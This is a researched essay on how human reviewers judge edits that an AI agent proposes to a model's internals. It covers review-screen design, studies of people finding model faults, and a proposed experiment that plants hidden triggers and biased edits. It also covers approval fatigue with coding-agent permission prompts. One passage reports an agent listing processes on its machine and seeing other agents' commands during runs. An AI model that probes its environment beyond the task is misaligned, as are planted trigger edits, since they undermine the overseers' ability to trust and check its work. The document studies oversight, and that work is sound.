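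One doctor on the team used GAM Changer on a model that predicts whether a child will receive treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The data covered 26,564 children at a large hospital. The model's temperature curve was roughly U-shaped, as the doctor expected, because both fever and an abnormally low temperature are signs of severe sepsis. But it also had a sharp peak at about 96°F (35.6°C). There is no physiological reason for a child at 96°F to be in more danger than a child at 95°F, so the doctor replaced the peak with a straight line from 95 to 96.5°F.

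The curve also dipped between 103 and 104°F. The team suspected that doctors often wait to see whether medicine brings such a fever down, which delays treatment and makes these children look healthier in the data than they are. The doctor flattened that dip and smoothed several smaller ones at higher temperatures, worried that a child could die because his temperature happened to fall in one of them. "Taking out unpredictable behaviors from a model to my mind is deeply safer," the doctor said. Removing the peak, unlike filling in the dips, lowers the predicted risk for some children, so the most important number to check for that edit is how many sick children near 96°F the model would now miss.

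An edit to a pneumonia model shows why the performance panel needs more than one setting. The model gave patients over 100 about the same risk of dying as patients 30 years younger, so the team raised the predicted risk for those over 100 to match that of slightly younger patients. The edited model wrongly predicted death for two more patients who had survived. This lowered accuracy by 0.0004 across the 5,000 patients loaded into the tool, which hardly anyone would notice, but the two errors made up 7% of the 28 patients whom the edit affected. The other panel showed that the affected patients were disproportionately women, because women tend to live longer.

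Wang and colleagues also asked seven data scientists to try the tool on a model that predicts loan repayment. All seven gave it the highest mark for enjoyment, but they disagreed about one of the suggested edits. The model gave lower scores to people with almost no debt, and five of the seven thought this made sense because such people have little experience of borrowing. Two of those five removed the pattern anyway, for different reasons, while another kept it and a fourth wanted to ask a finance expert first. The clear display helped them discuss the edit but didn't lead them to agree on it. The study didn't test whether anyone would reject a harmful edit.

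### Why a neural network needs a different screen

When a doctor replaces a curve $f_j$ with a new curve $f_j'$, the log-odds for each patient change by exactly

$$f_j'(x_j) - f_j(x_j)$$

Nothing else about the patient affects this amount. If an edit lowers the temperature curve by 0.5 at 96°F, the log-odds for every child at 96°F fall by 0.5, so a risk of 50% becomes 38% and a risk of 5% becomes 3%. A drawing of the old and new curves therefore shows the edit's whole effect on the model's scores, even for patients who are not in the data. It doesn't show whether the new scores are better for patients, so the tool also needs a performance panel.

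A single curve can't show the effect of an edit to a neural network. The effect on the model's output for a 78-year-old can depend on the patient's other illnesses, the wording of the notes, and the words the model has already written in its answer. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a patient give more than a million combinations, and the edit could affect the output differently for each one. A screen can show only a sample of these effects, so the reviewer also needs to know who chose the sample and what it leaves out.

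### What to put on the screen

There is no standard list, but the problems with explanations, predictions and tests suggest nine items.

The screen should first state the intended change precisely enough to check against results. A surgeon could check "Recommend surgery for about 70% of healthy patients over 75, up from 40%, and leave drug doses alone," but "Reduce age bias" is too vague. Barez notes that it may be unclear how much weight on age is too much, and wants the agent to ask the expert when a request is ambiguous.

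The screen should next show the evidence for the explanation, including cases where the explanation failed, because an edit to the wrong component can still fix the cases that prompted it.

The screen should also show alternative edits and the option of no edit. In Barez's plan, the surgeon sees only the agent's choice and can compare it only with the fault that led to the request, which makes almost any edit look good. If the screen also shows a weaker edit and the option of adding an instruction to the prompt, the surgeon can see what harms come with the stronger edit's extra benefit. Choosing between them is a medical judgement about which harms matter most to patients.

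The screen should show how the edit changes the target behavior, measured on cases not used to develop the edit. It should give the number and source of those cases beside the result so that the reviewer can judge how far to trust it.

The screen should show side effects by subgroup, with a range of uncertainty for each. *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (2021) describes a model that sorts heartbeats into four types. It classified 98.3% of the test heartbeats correctly, but only about 70% of those belonging to two rare types, which made up 3.5% of the data. The range matters because results from small groups can vary widely by chance. If unsafe answers rise from one in 20 patients to three in 20, the edit may have done harm, or the increase may be due to chance.

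The worst-affected group may also be the overlap of two broader ones. *The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that lets users split a model's results by several features at once. The paper cites earlier research on three commercial image classifiers, all of which performed worst on women with darker skin. Separate figures for women and for people with darker skin would have understated that problem.

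Before-and-after examples let the surgeon use medical knowledge that summary figures don't draw on. The screen should include some random pairs, to show what the edit usually does, and the worst pairs anyone found. Wexler and colleagues' program offers a quick way to look for the worst pairs by plotting every case by the scores that two models give it. Cases on which the models agree lie near a diagonal line, and the biggest disagreements lie furthest from it. Users can also change one fact about a case and run it again, so a surgeon could change "78" to "48" in a record and compare the advice from the original and edited models.

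The screen should also list what nobody tested, because otherwise a reviewer can't tell a missing test from one that found no problems. A reviewer who sees a page of good results has no reason to think about the patients the tests left out.

The reviewer should know who produced the evidence, because an agent that wrote the edit, chose the test cases and scored the answers could make the same mistake in all three steps. A record of the agent's work helps. In *Weight-space programming and mechanistic interpretability for model editing in particle physics* (2026), researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 edit networks that classify sprays of particles. They fixed the task descriptions before the runs, recorded every command the agent gave, and published all the edits it submitted, with their scores. The records showed that in two runs the agent had listed the processes on its machine and seen the commands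 of other agents working at the same time. A reviewer who saw only the final scores would have had no reason to ask whether those runs were independent.

Last, the screen should explain how to undo the edit. It should identify the saved weights, list any later edits that depend on this one, and name the results that would make the hospital withdraw the edit. The surgeon can accept more uncertainty about an edit that engineers can reverse within minutes.

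### Disputed choices in the design

A single overall score is quick to read and lets engineers rank dozens of candidate edits. But it depends on a choice about how many better surgery recommendations make up for one unsafe dose, and the reviewer can't see that choice. Separate measures avoid this problem, though they can persuade reviewers for the wrong reasons.

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Half saw only its overall verdict. The others also saw one verdict based on the photographs and one based on the car's specifications. These extra verdicts raised the share of correct advice people accepted from 69.8% to 74.7%, but lowered the share of wrong advice they rejected from 41.9% to 35.8%. People were swayed when the two verdicts agreed,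 although the researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement made the AI no more likely to be right. When the verdicts conflicted, people decided much as they would have without them.

A column of passed tests could sway a surgeon in the same way, especially if all the tests used the same records and so had the same gaps. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict, and explaining the conflict. For a model edit, hiding every passed test would also hide which tests someone had run. A better layout would put failures and the worst-affected groups at the top and leave the passes in a list the reviewer can open. The experiment involved verdicts on cars, not measurements of harm, so it supports taking care with the layout but not going back to one score.

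Designers also disagree about whether to show a recommendation at once or only after the reviewer has made a judgement. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it. A simulated AI identified that ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others saw the suggestion only after choosing an answer, waiting 30 seconds, or clicking a button. The table shows how well people picked the ingredient to remove.

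| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Suggestion delayed, on request or after a first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The three designs that made people think first did not differ significantly from one another. They reduced the harm from bad suggestions, but people who never saw a suggestion still did far better on those meals. People also found these designs more complex, and when the AI was wrong, they tended to do worse with the designs they preferred and trusted more. On the full task, which included choosing a replacement, only people who enjoy demanding mental work gained significantly. A hospital that chose the review screen its surgeons liked best could easily pick the one that protects patients least.

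Early judgement also has a drawback, because a reviewer who commits to a firm opinion too soon may dismiss good evidence. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) includes a small exploratory analysis of 27 people who answered puzzles before seeing an AI's answer. When the two answers differed, the odds of switching to the AI's answer were 42% lower for each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale, after allowing for which answers were right. Someone with a 50% chance of switching at one level of confidence would have a 37% chance at the next level up.

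The surgeon can't guess an edit's side effects without evidence, so the screen should show the evidence before the agent's recommendation. It could first show pairs of answers without revealing which model wrote them, and ask which answer is safer. It could then show the measurements, followed by the agent's advice to approve or reject the edit. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes an experiment with a similar sequence. Participants made a prediction and rated their confidence, read the AI's advice, and had to pick out the features it had highlighted before making a final decision. Recording the surgeon's judgement before and after the advice would also let a hospital see how often the advice changes the surgeon's mind.

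The hardest choice is how much detail to show. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) describes experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a simple formula. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some saw the formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom. It therefore priced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high. People who could see the formula corrected that mistake less than people who could not, although the formula should have made the mistake obvious.

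The researchers suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd apartment. When they added a warning in a further experiment that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, the difference between the groups essentially disappeared. There was also no difference when people estimated all the prices before seeing the formula. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues therefore suggest flagging unusual cases and hiding a model's internals until the user asks for them. Their participants were members of the public, and doctors reading medical evidence might cope better with detail.

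Mishra and colleagues' results suggest that extra detail can also make people more likely to accept advice, whether it is right or wrong. People who saw the separate verdicts and written explanations made the right decision 66.9% of the time, compared with 61.8% for people who saw only the overall verdict. They accepted more of the correct advice (77.4% against 67.8%) but rejected less of the wrong advice (35.4% against 43.8%). Their decisions were better overall because most of the advice was right. If only a quarter of it had been right and people had behaved the same way, the more detailed screen would have lowered correct decisions from 50% to 46%. At these rates, the extra detail helps only when at least 47% of the advice is right, and a hospital can't assume that about the edits an agent proposes.

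The kind of detail also matters. In the heartbeat study, 14 doctors used a display that marked which parts of a signal had influenced the model, and they often talked themselves into accepting its wrong answers. When they saw similar heartbeats from the data, they could better tell whether a heartbeat was ambiguous or the model had learned poorly. This evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers observed the doctors thinking aloud and did not count correct decisions. It favours a first page with real patient cases, clear warnings and few internal measurements, with the technical evidence one click away for an engineer.

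### A review sheet for the surgery edit

The sheet below applies the list to the edit that should reduce the weight on age. All the numbers are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intended change | Recommend surgery for about 70% of healthy patients aged 75 or over, up from 40%. Change the safety of drug-dose advice in fewer than 1% of cases. |
| Evidence for the explanation | In 400 cases, the component responded to age in both healthy and ill patients. It failed in 31, mostly records with only a date of birth. |
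| Target effect | 40% before and 70% after (95% range 64% to 76%), in 200 unseen patients from another hospital |
| Options: surgery rate in the target group, and unsafe doses among 60 frail patients with kidney disease | This edit: 70%, 15 unsafe doses. Half-strength edit: 55%, 7. Instruction in the prompt: 64%, 3. No edit: 40%, 3. |
| Side effects | See the table of drug doses below |
| Worst example found | A frail 84-year-old with kidney disease. Before: half the usual dose of a heart drug. After: the full dose. |
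| Not tested | Notes in languages other than English, and conversations with more than one question |
| Who produced the evidence | The agent that wrote the edit chose the records. Two pharmacists judged the doses without knowing which model had suggested them. |
| How to undo it | Restore the weights saved on 2 March. No later edit depends on this one. |

The engineers ran both models on the same 3,000 random records, and the pharmacists marked each dose as safe or unsafe.

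| Patients | Records | Unsafe before | Unsafe after | Change in percentage points (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 or over, frail, with kidney disease | 60 | 3 (5.0%) | 15 (25.0%) | +20.0 (+9 to +31) |
| 75 or over, frail, healthy kidneys | 300 | 15 (5.0%) | 13 (4.3%) | −0.7 (−2.7 to +1.4) |
| 75 or over, not frail | 540 | 14 (2.6%) | 11 (2.0%) | −0.6 (−1.8 to +0.6) |
| Under 75 | 2,100 | 30 (1.4%) | 26 (1.2%) | −0.2 (−0.6 to +0.2) |
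| All patients | 3,000 | 62 (2.1%) | 65 (2.2%) | +0.1 (−0.4 to +0.6) |

Across all patients, the edit added three unsafe answers in 3,000, which could easily be chance. But among frail patients with kidney disease, 13 answers became unsafe and only one became safe. If each changed answer were as likely to improve as to get worse, a split this uneven would occur about once in 550 trials. Even with four groups, the chance that at least one would show such a split is below 1%.

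If the hospital's 10,000 patients a year resemble this sample, 200 are in the harmed group. Each year, about 40 more patients in that group would get unsafe advice, while about 30 fewer of the other 9,800 would, so the average barely changes.

The proposer also wrongly predicted that fewer than 1% of the 3,000 records would change. Across the four groups, 27 answers became unsafe and 24 became safe, for a total of 51 changes, or 1.7%. The surgeon should reject this edit. Adding an instruction to the prompt instead achieves 24 of the edit's 30 percentage points of improvement in surgery advice, without increasing unsafe doses in the group that the edit harms.

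A poorer screen could lead the same surgeon to approve the edit without containing a single false number:

| Recommendation: approve | Before | After | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery recommended for healthy patients aged 75 or over | 40% | 70% | Target met |
| Unsafe drug-dose advice | 2.1% | 2.2% | No significant change |
| Score on medical exam questions | 81% | 81% | No change |

A breakdown by age alone would not have revealed the problem. Among all patients aged 75 or over, unsafe advice rises from 3.6% to 4.3%, which is within the range of chance, because the 60 harmed patients make up only a fifteenth of that group. Showing ten random before-and-after pairs would not have helped much either, since there would be only about a 4% chance that any of them came from the 13 patients whose advice became unsafe. Sorting the pairs by how much the dose had changed would put the 84-year-old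 near the top.

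## How well experts judge edits, and how to test it

A good review sheet helps only if the reviewer can tell a harmful edit from a sound one. No published controlled study appears to have had people approve or reject proposed edits to a neural network's internals. In the closest studies, people made edits themselves or looked for faults in a model that nobody was editing.

### Correcting a model with a slider

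Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Action*, watched eight machine-learning researchers and engineers correct CLIP, a model that matches pictures to words. They used SemanticLens, a web tool that splits CLIP's activations into components with a sparse autoencoder and ranks the components by how much each contributed to a prediction. For each component, the user sees a short description and the pictures that activate it most. A slider changes the component's activation from $a$ to

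$$a' = a(1+m)$$

where $m$ runs from −1, which switches the component off, to 1, which doubles it. The tool then shows the new prediction for that picture.

Each participant worked on two faults. In the first, text in a picture overrode what the picture showed, so the model mistook a banana for a zebra. In the second, replacing a man with a woman shifted the model's prediction towards lower-status jobs. Participants first saw only the ranking and descriptions, and got the slider once they had formed a theory or stopped making progress.

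All eight fixed both faults, averaging 2.1 attempts for the first and 1.5 for the second. One fixed the first fault on the fourth attempt without recognising the problem or the component behind it. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the person who made it understood the fault.

Only one participant understood what the slider did. Four thought it adjusted the model's weights, and one thought it fine-tuned the model. A reviewer with either belief would be wrong about how long the change lasts and how to undo it. Seven of the eight participants switched components off, while only two strengthened any. Labarta and colleagues suspect that the screen encouraged this because it ranked components by their contribution to the wrong answer.

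The participants raised sensible worries, although seven of them had never steered a model. Three feared that a local fix would have side effects elsewhere, and one of them asked for a global score to show whether the fix was worth them. Three pointed out that correcting single predictions doesn't show that a correction generalises. After using the slider, six based their trust on how the model had responded. This is a better reason for trust than a plausible explanation, but they had seen the response on only a few pictures.

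Both faults were visible in the pictures, and participants saw the correct answers. Everyone succeeded, so the results can't distinguish good judges from poor ones. Labarta and colleagues warn against expecting the same success with subtler faults. They know of only two earlier studies that measured how steering affects users. One asked 12 people about the usability of a tool, and the other asked 190 people how much emotion they perceived in steered text.

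### Choosing which features to remove

Other researchers have compared people's choice of edit with an automated or random choice. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks et al., 2024) introduced SHIFT, in which a person inspects the features a classifier relies on and removes those irrelevant to its task. The classifier in the study sorted short biographies into professors and nurses. In its training data, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so it could learn to sort by gender instead of profession.

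The classifier relied on 67 features. The researchers looked at the texts that most activated each one, judged 55 of the features irrelevant, and switched those off. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

| Version of the classifier | Accuracy on profession | Accuracy on gender (50% is chance) | Accuracy on profession in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
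| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Without the 55 features the researchers chose | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Without 55 features chosen automatically | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The automated method used gender labels, which the researchers had done without, to find and remove the 55 features that most helped the classifier predict gender. The researchers still did as well on average and 13 points better on the worst group. This is the best evidence that people can choose a useful edit by reading features, but it comes from one set of choices by the inventors of the method. They did not compare their edit with removing 55 features at random, and critics have pointed out that the task was simple. In 2025, Casademunt and colleagues applied the idea to training in a method called concept ablation fine-tuning, where people again choose what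 to remove.

A language model can do the judging in place of a person. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, showed Claude 3.5 Sonnet the texts that activated each feature and the words the feature promoted, and asked how closely the feature related to gender or profession. They compared its answers with 60 labels they had written by hand, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. After they adjusted the instructions to reduce disagreements, kappa was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession.

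Karvonen and colleagues used SHIFT to compare autoencoders, and the scores with and without this judge had a correlation of 0.81. For this purpose, measuring each feature's effect on gender gave much the same result as also having a judge read the features. But that measurement requires knowing in advance that gender is the problem. Reading the features is more useful when nobody knows what is wrong, as when a reviewer looks for side effects.

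*Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) reports a larger experiment with outside judges. Thirty machine-learning practitioners and researchers edited image classifiers that decide by adding up weighted, named concepts such as "cat". These models are much easier to read than a language model and closer to the curves in GAM Changer. In each of nine scenarios, the training pictures paired one class with a misleading concept. For example, every training picture of a keyboard included a cat, but none of the test pictures of keyboards did. Participants saw the ten concepts that counted most towards that class and chose which to remove, without seeing how accurate the model was.

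Participants took an average of 34 seconds per scenario and removed between three and four concepts. Accuracy on the affected class rose from 62.0% to 71.9%, whereas removing the same number of concepts at random lowered accuracy to 60.4%. An automated search that could check its choices against the test pictures reached 74.0%, so people achieved more than 80% of its gain without being able to make those checks.

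All 30 participants improved the models on average, but only eight did so in every scenario. The other 22 each made at least one edit that didn't help, and they couldn't have known because the researchers withheld all the results until the end. The reported accuracy covers only the affected class, so it would not show whether an edit made the model worse at recognising mice or monitors.

### Noticing that something is wrong

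A reviewer has to notice problems that nobody has pointed out, and people are much worse at this. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave eleven data scientists a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, and one of two widely used tools for explaining models. The exercise contained six problems common in such work. In one, the researchers had replaced the ages of a tenth of the high earners with 38, the average, which made the model's predictions spike at that age.

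The eleven participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems on average. Four questioned the spike at 38, and only one noticed that "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" were the same category. Yet participants rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One accepted the spike and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it".

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw the tools' real charts. The rest saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to matter most. People who saw the false charts had less confidence in the model but rated it no less ready for use. About two-thirds of all participants rated it ready, and few in either group mentioned any suspicion. The readiness rating matters most here because reviewers have to decide whether to approve an edit.

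People with more machine learning experience read the charts more accurately and rated the model less ready. Training reviewers might therefore help, although a surgeon would bring medical knowledge rather than machine learning experience.

A fixed procedure can also help. Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, asked 65 strategy-game players who had not studied AI to find faults in an AI that plays a strategy game. Everyone saw the same chart of the AI's reasoning, which showed the moves it had considered, what it expected to happen next, and its estimated chance of winning. The chart contained ten known faults. In one, the AI expected a building to produce two units in a round, although the rules allow only one.

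About half the participants searched however they liked. The others followed a procedure based on the US Army's after-action review. They wrote down what the AI had done, why, and what they would change. They had to finish one row of the chart before starting another.

| | Own method | Fixed procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 6.3 | 13.2 |
| Share of the ten faults found | 8% | 23% |
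| Share of reports that were real faults | 12% | 18% |

The group with the procedure did better on every fault. It also spent more time, which may explain part of the gain, though its members did not report a significantly heavier workload. In Oregon State University's *Pulling back the curtain on neural networks*, project leader Alan Fern says that good tools are "only part of the story". People's success had varied widely when they explored freely. A hospital could apply this by requiring the surgeon to record, for each group of patients, what changed, why, and whether the change is acceptable.

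Even with the procedure, people missed about three-quarters of the faults, and most of what they reported was not a fault. Khanna and colleagues limited the sessions to two hours, which they thought was too short. They also exaggerated some of the faults because people in early trials rarely noticed them at their natural size, whereas an edit's side effects would not be exaggerated.

### The decision these studies leave out

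Most of these studies tested whether people can make a useful edit. Someone making an edit knows what they want to change and can often see at once whether it changed. A reviewer receives an edit that already achieves its goal and has to check whether it causes harm elsewhere, so people who are good at making edits may not be good at reviewing them.

The studies of fault-finding are closer to a reviewer's job, but they didn't include a sound model for comparison. In Kaur and colleagues' study, the model had faults whichever charts people saw, so rejecting it was always reasonable. Khanna and colleagues told participants that the AI would lose and asked them to find its problems. A reviewer who distrusts everything would do well in both studies but would be useless in a hospital, where most proposed edits may be sound.

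### Catch rate, false rejection rate and d′

Measuring how well a reviewer judges edits requires both the catch rate, which is the share of harmful edits they reject, and the false rejection rate, which is the share of sound edits they reject. Either rate alone can mislead, because a reviewer can catch every harmful edit by rejecting everything, or avoid every false rejection by approving everything. If the two rates are equal, the reviewer's decisions are unrelated to whether the edits are harmful.

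A measure called d′ ("d prime") combines the two:

$$d' = z(\text{catch rate}) - z(\text{false rejection rate})$$

Here $z$ converts a rate into a position on a standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. In this model, each edit gives the reviewer an impression of danger, and the reviewer rejects the edit if that impression passes some threshold. Impressions of sound edits form one bell curve, and impressions of harmful edits form another of the same width, higher up the scale. The distance between their peaks, in standard deviations, is d′. A more cautious reviewer lowers the threshold, which raises both rates but leaves d′ the same.

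| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 80% | 50% |
| False rejection rate | 40% | 10% |
| d′ | 0.84 + 0.25 = 1.1 | 0 + 1.28 = 1.3 |
| Catch rate if the reviewer rejected 10% of sound edits | 43% | 50% |
| Catch rate if the reviewer rejected 40% of sound edits | 80% | 85% |

Reviewer A catches more harmful edits than Reviewer B but is worse at telling harmful edits from sound ones. If both wrongly rejected sound edits at the same rate, whatever that rate was, Reviewer B would catch more harmful edits.

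A hospital might still prefer A's decisions to B's. Suppose 10 of 100 proposed edits are harmful. A approves two of the harmful ones and rejects 36 sound ones, while B approves five harmful ones and rejects nine sound ones. A stops three more harmful edits than B but also rejects 27 more sound ones, which is worthwhile if approving a harmful edit does more than nine times as much damage as rejecting a sound one. It would be better still to keep B and ask B to be more cautious.

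In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, people who saw extra verdicts rejected both wrong and correct advice less often. A rough calculation from the averages gives a d′ of 0.3 with or without the extra verdicts, so the verdicts made people more willing to accept advice but no better at judging it.

Small samples give only a rough value of d′. If reviewer A's rates came from 40 harmful and 40 sound edits, the 95% range for d′ would be about 0.5 to 1.7. To tell A from B reliably, each would have to review about 1,800 harmful and 1,800 sound edits, far more than any surgeon will ever review. A hospital can therefore use many reviewers to measure a review process, but it can't rank individual reviewers who are this close. Rates of exactly 0% or 100% need an adjustment, because $z$ is then infinite. A common adjustment adds half a rejection to the count and one edit to the total,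 so 10 rejections out of 10 become 10.5 out of 11.

### Planting harmful edits

Barez proposes testing his system on models with planted defects, so the researchers know what is wrong with each model. The expert and the system then have to find and correct the defect. The missing experiment would put the same kinds of defect into proposed edits and ask experts to approve or reject them.

| Defect in Barez's scenarios | A planted edit to the surgery model |
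|---|---|
| A hidden trigger | Corrects the weight on age, but recommends surgery for anyone whose notes contain a certain phrase |
| A bias against one group | Corrects the weight on age, but takes women's symptoms less seriously |
| A false fact | Corrects the weight on age, but raises the dose of a blood thinner that the model treats as safe |
| Stated reasons that don't match the real ones | Corrects the weight on age, but lets the referring doctor's name affect the advice while the model cites only vital signs |

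All four planted edits achieve the target effect, because otherwise reviewers could reject them without noticing the side effect. The sound edits should have some small, harmless side effects, so that reviewers can't identify a planted edit just by finding a bad number on the sheet.

Before the experiment, a panel of doctors should define what counts as harmful, such as a rise of more than five percentage points in unsafe advice for any group of patients. Engineers should then test every edit on a trial copy of the model, using far more cases than the reviewers will see. They should test even the supposedly sound edits, because a reviewer who rejects one may have found a real fault. They should never apply the planted edits to the model used to treat patients.

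The researchers would assign surgeons at random to three groups. Everyone would see the intended change, the explanation, the target effect and the same 20 before-and-after answers. Only the predicted side effects would differ:

- One group sees no predictions.
- One group sees accurate predictions, based on the tests of the trial copy.
- One group sees misleading predictions, which hide the harm from harmful edits and invent some for sound ones.

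For a harmful edit, two or three of the 20 answers should show the harm. If none did, a surgeon with no predictions or misleading ones could not detect it, and the experiment would test the prediction sheet rather than the surgeon's judgment. Kaur and colleagues set a precedent for the misleading group by showing participants false charts, and their results suggest that many people will notice something odd and approve the edit anyway. The researchers should tell participants about the deception afterwards.

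The baseline for the surgeons is an automated check on the same edits. The simplest check rejects an edit if advice gets significantly worse for any group of patients. A stronger one would add the automated search by Pope and colleagues, which can find changes that don't affect the scores. Comparing the surgeons only with a weak check would overstate how well they judge edits.

Researchers also need to measure the automated check's false rejection rate, which is how often it rejects a good edit. Pope and colleagues included the Harry Potter unlearning to see whether their procedure could recognise an edit with few side effects. Barez suggests introducing side effects on purpose, then measuring how many the automated check detects, how often it flags a successful edit, and whether it identifies what went wrong.

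### What to record

Barez lists three measures for experts: the share of planted errors they find, how quickly they find them, and how often they flag correct answers as wrong. He defines these for errors in a model's answers, but the first and last apply directly to edits, as the catch rate and the false rejection rate. Comparing speed makes sense only between groups that judge about equally well, because a reviewer who approves everything can be very fast.

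Barez's measures for edits are how often the edit fixes the problem, whether the fix extends to related cases, how much else changes, and whether the correction lasts. The panel could use these to decide which edits count as sound. He also warns that experts may say they are satisfied with explanations that don't help them, so the researchers should rely on the experts' decisions instead of their opinions.

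Surgeons should give a reason for each rejection, and the researchers should score the reason separately from the decision, much as Khanna and colleagues gave separate credit for locating a fault and for describing it. A surgeon who rejects the edit with the blood-thinner fault because its explanation is badly written has stopped a harmful edit, but would probably approve it if the explanation were better written.

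### How many judgements the experiment needs

To tell a catch rate $p_1$ from a catch rate $p_2$, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

independent judgements of harmful edits. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the groups are really equal, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For rates of 30% and 60%,

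$$n = \frac{7.84 \times (0.21+0.24)}{0.09} \approx 39$$

so about 40 judgements per group are enough. Smaller differences need many more. Telling 50% from 60% takes about 380 per group. Sound edits need their own calculation, and detecting a rise in the false rejection rate from 10% to 25% takes about 100.

Forty judgements are independent only if they come from 40 surgeons, each judging a different harmful edit. If each surgeon judges four harmful edits, their answers will be somewhat correlated, because some surgeons are more suspicious than others. With a correlation of 0.1 between one surgeon's judgements, the number needed per group grows by a factor of $1 + 3 \times 0.1 = 1.3$, from 40 to 52. This requires 13 surgeons in each of the three groups, or 39 altogether. If each surgeon also judges four sound edits and spends 15 minutes on every edit, a session takes two hours.

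The experiment would need 52 different planted edits, each appearing once in every group. If the researchers showed everyone the same four, the results would mostly reflect how hard those four were to spot.

### Reading the results

Suppose the experiment produced the following results, from 40 independent judgements of each kind in every group. All the numbers are invented.

| | Harmful edits rejected | Sound edits rejected | d′ |
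|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeons with no predictions | 12 of 40 (30%) | 4 of 40 (10%) | 0.8 |
| Surgeons with accurate predictions | 24 of 40 (60%) | 4 of 40 (10%) | 1.5 |
| Surgeons with misleading predictions | 6 of 40 (15%) | 8 of 40 (20%) | −0.2 |
| Automated check alone | 26 of 40 (65%) | 2 of 40 (5%) | 2.0 |

Accurate predictions doubled the catch rate without making surgeons reject more sound edits, which strongly supports showing them. Surgeons given misleading predictions could no longer tell harmful edits from sound ones, even though the before-and-after answers still showed the harm. The fall in the catch rate from 30% to 15% could be due to chance, and confirming it would take about 120 judgements per group. But surgeons given misleading predictions clearly did much worse than those given accurate ones, so the safety of the process would depend on whoever produces the predictions.

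The automated check did better than any group of surgeons, but surgeons could still help by catching some of the 14 harmful edits it missed. If surgeons with accurate predictions rejected seven of those, the two together would stop 33 of the 40 harmful edits, or 83%, while rejecting at most six of the 40 sound ones. If the surgeons rejected none of the 14, their review would add only delay and a few false rejections. Hospitals therefore most need to know how often surgeons catch harmful edits that the check misses. To measure this well, the researchers should include many planted edits that get past the check.

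Catch rates from such an experiment would probably be higher than in ordinary work, because half the edits would be harmful, the surgeons would know someone was studying their decisions, and they would judge only eight edits in a session. In a hospital, a surgeon might approve 50 sound edits in a row before seeing a harmful one.

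## How repeated approval turns into a formality

The largest study of people approving what an AI proposes comes from programming. Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool, can ask the user for permission before running a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests but rejected 39% of the plans the AI presented for upcoming work.

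Most commands are harmless, so the 97% alone is weak evidence. Anthropic therefore had a research firm run coding sessions with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, the firm replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused the command. A separate AI model that automatically checks each command blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

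Adding the testers to the check would also have helped little. The check let through 116 dangerous commands, and the testers stopped six of those, so using both would have raised the number of dangerous commands stopped from 937 to 943.

Testers caught about 17% of the planted dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking through quickly from the start.

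### How far this applies to model edits

Reviewers of model edits have some advantages over these testers. A hospital might consider a few edits a month and set time aside for them, while developers can face dozens or hundreds of prompts a day, each interrupting other work. A surgeon whose own patients would get the edited model's advice also has more at stake than the testers, who weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose.

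The 39% figure also suggests that people look harder at bigger and rarer decisions, although a user may reject a plan because they prefer another approach. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split in a survey of 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an AI wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Careful reviewers can be careless about whatever they regard as routine, so how well they check edits to a network depends heavily on whether those edits come to feel routine.

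In another respect, edits are harder to review than the planted commands. Most testers approved those commands even though they were visibly dangerous, and a harmful edit looks like a sound one until someone tests it on the right patients. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to an AI's output when it is harder to verify.

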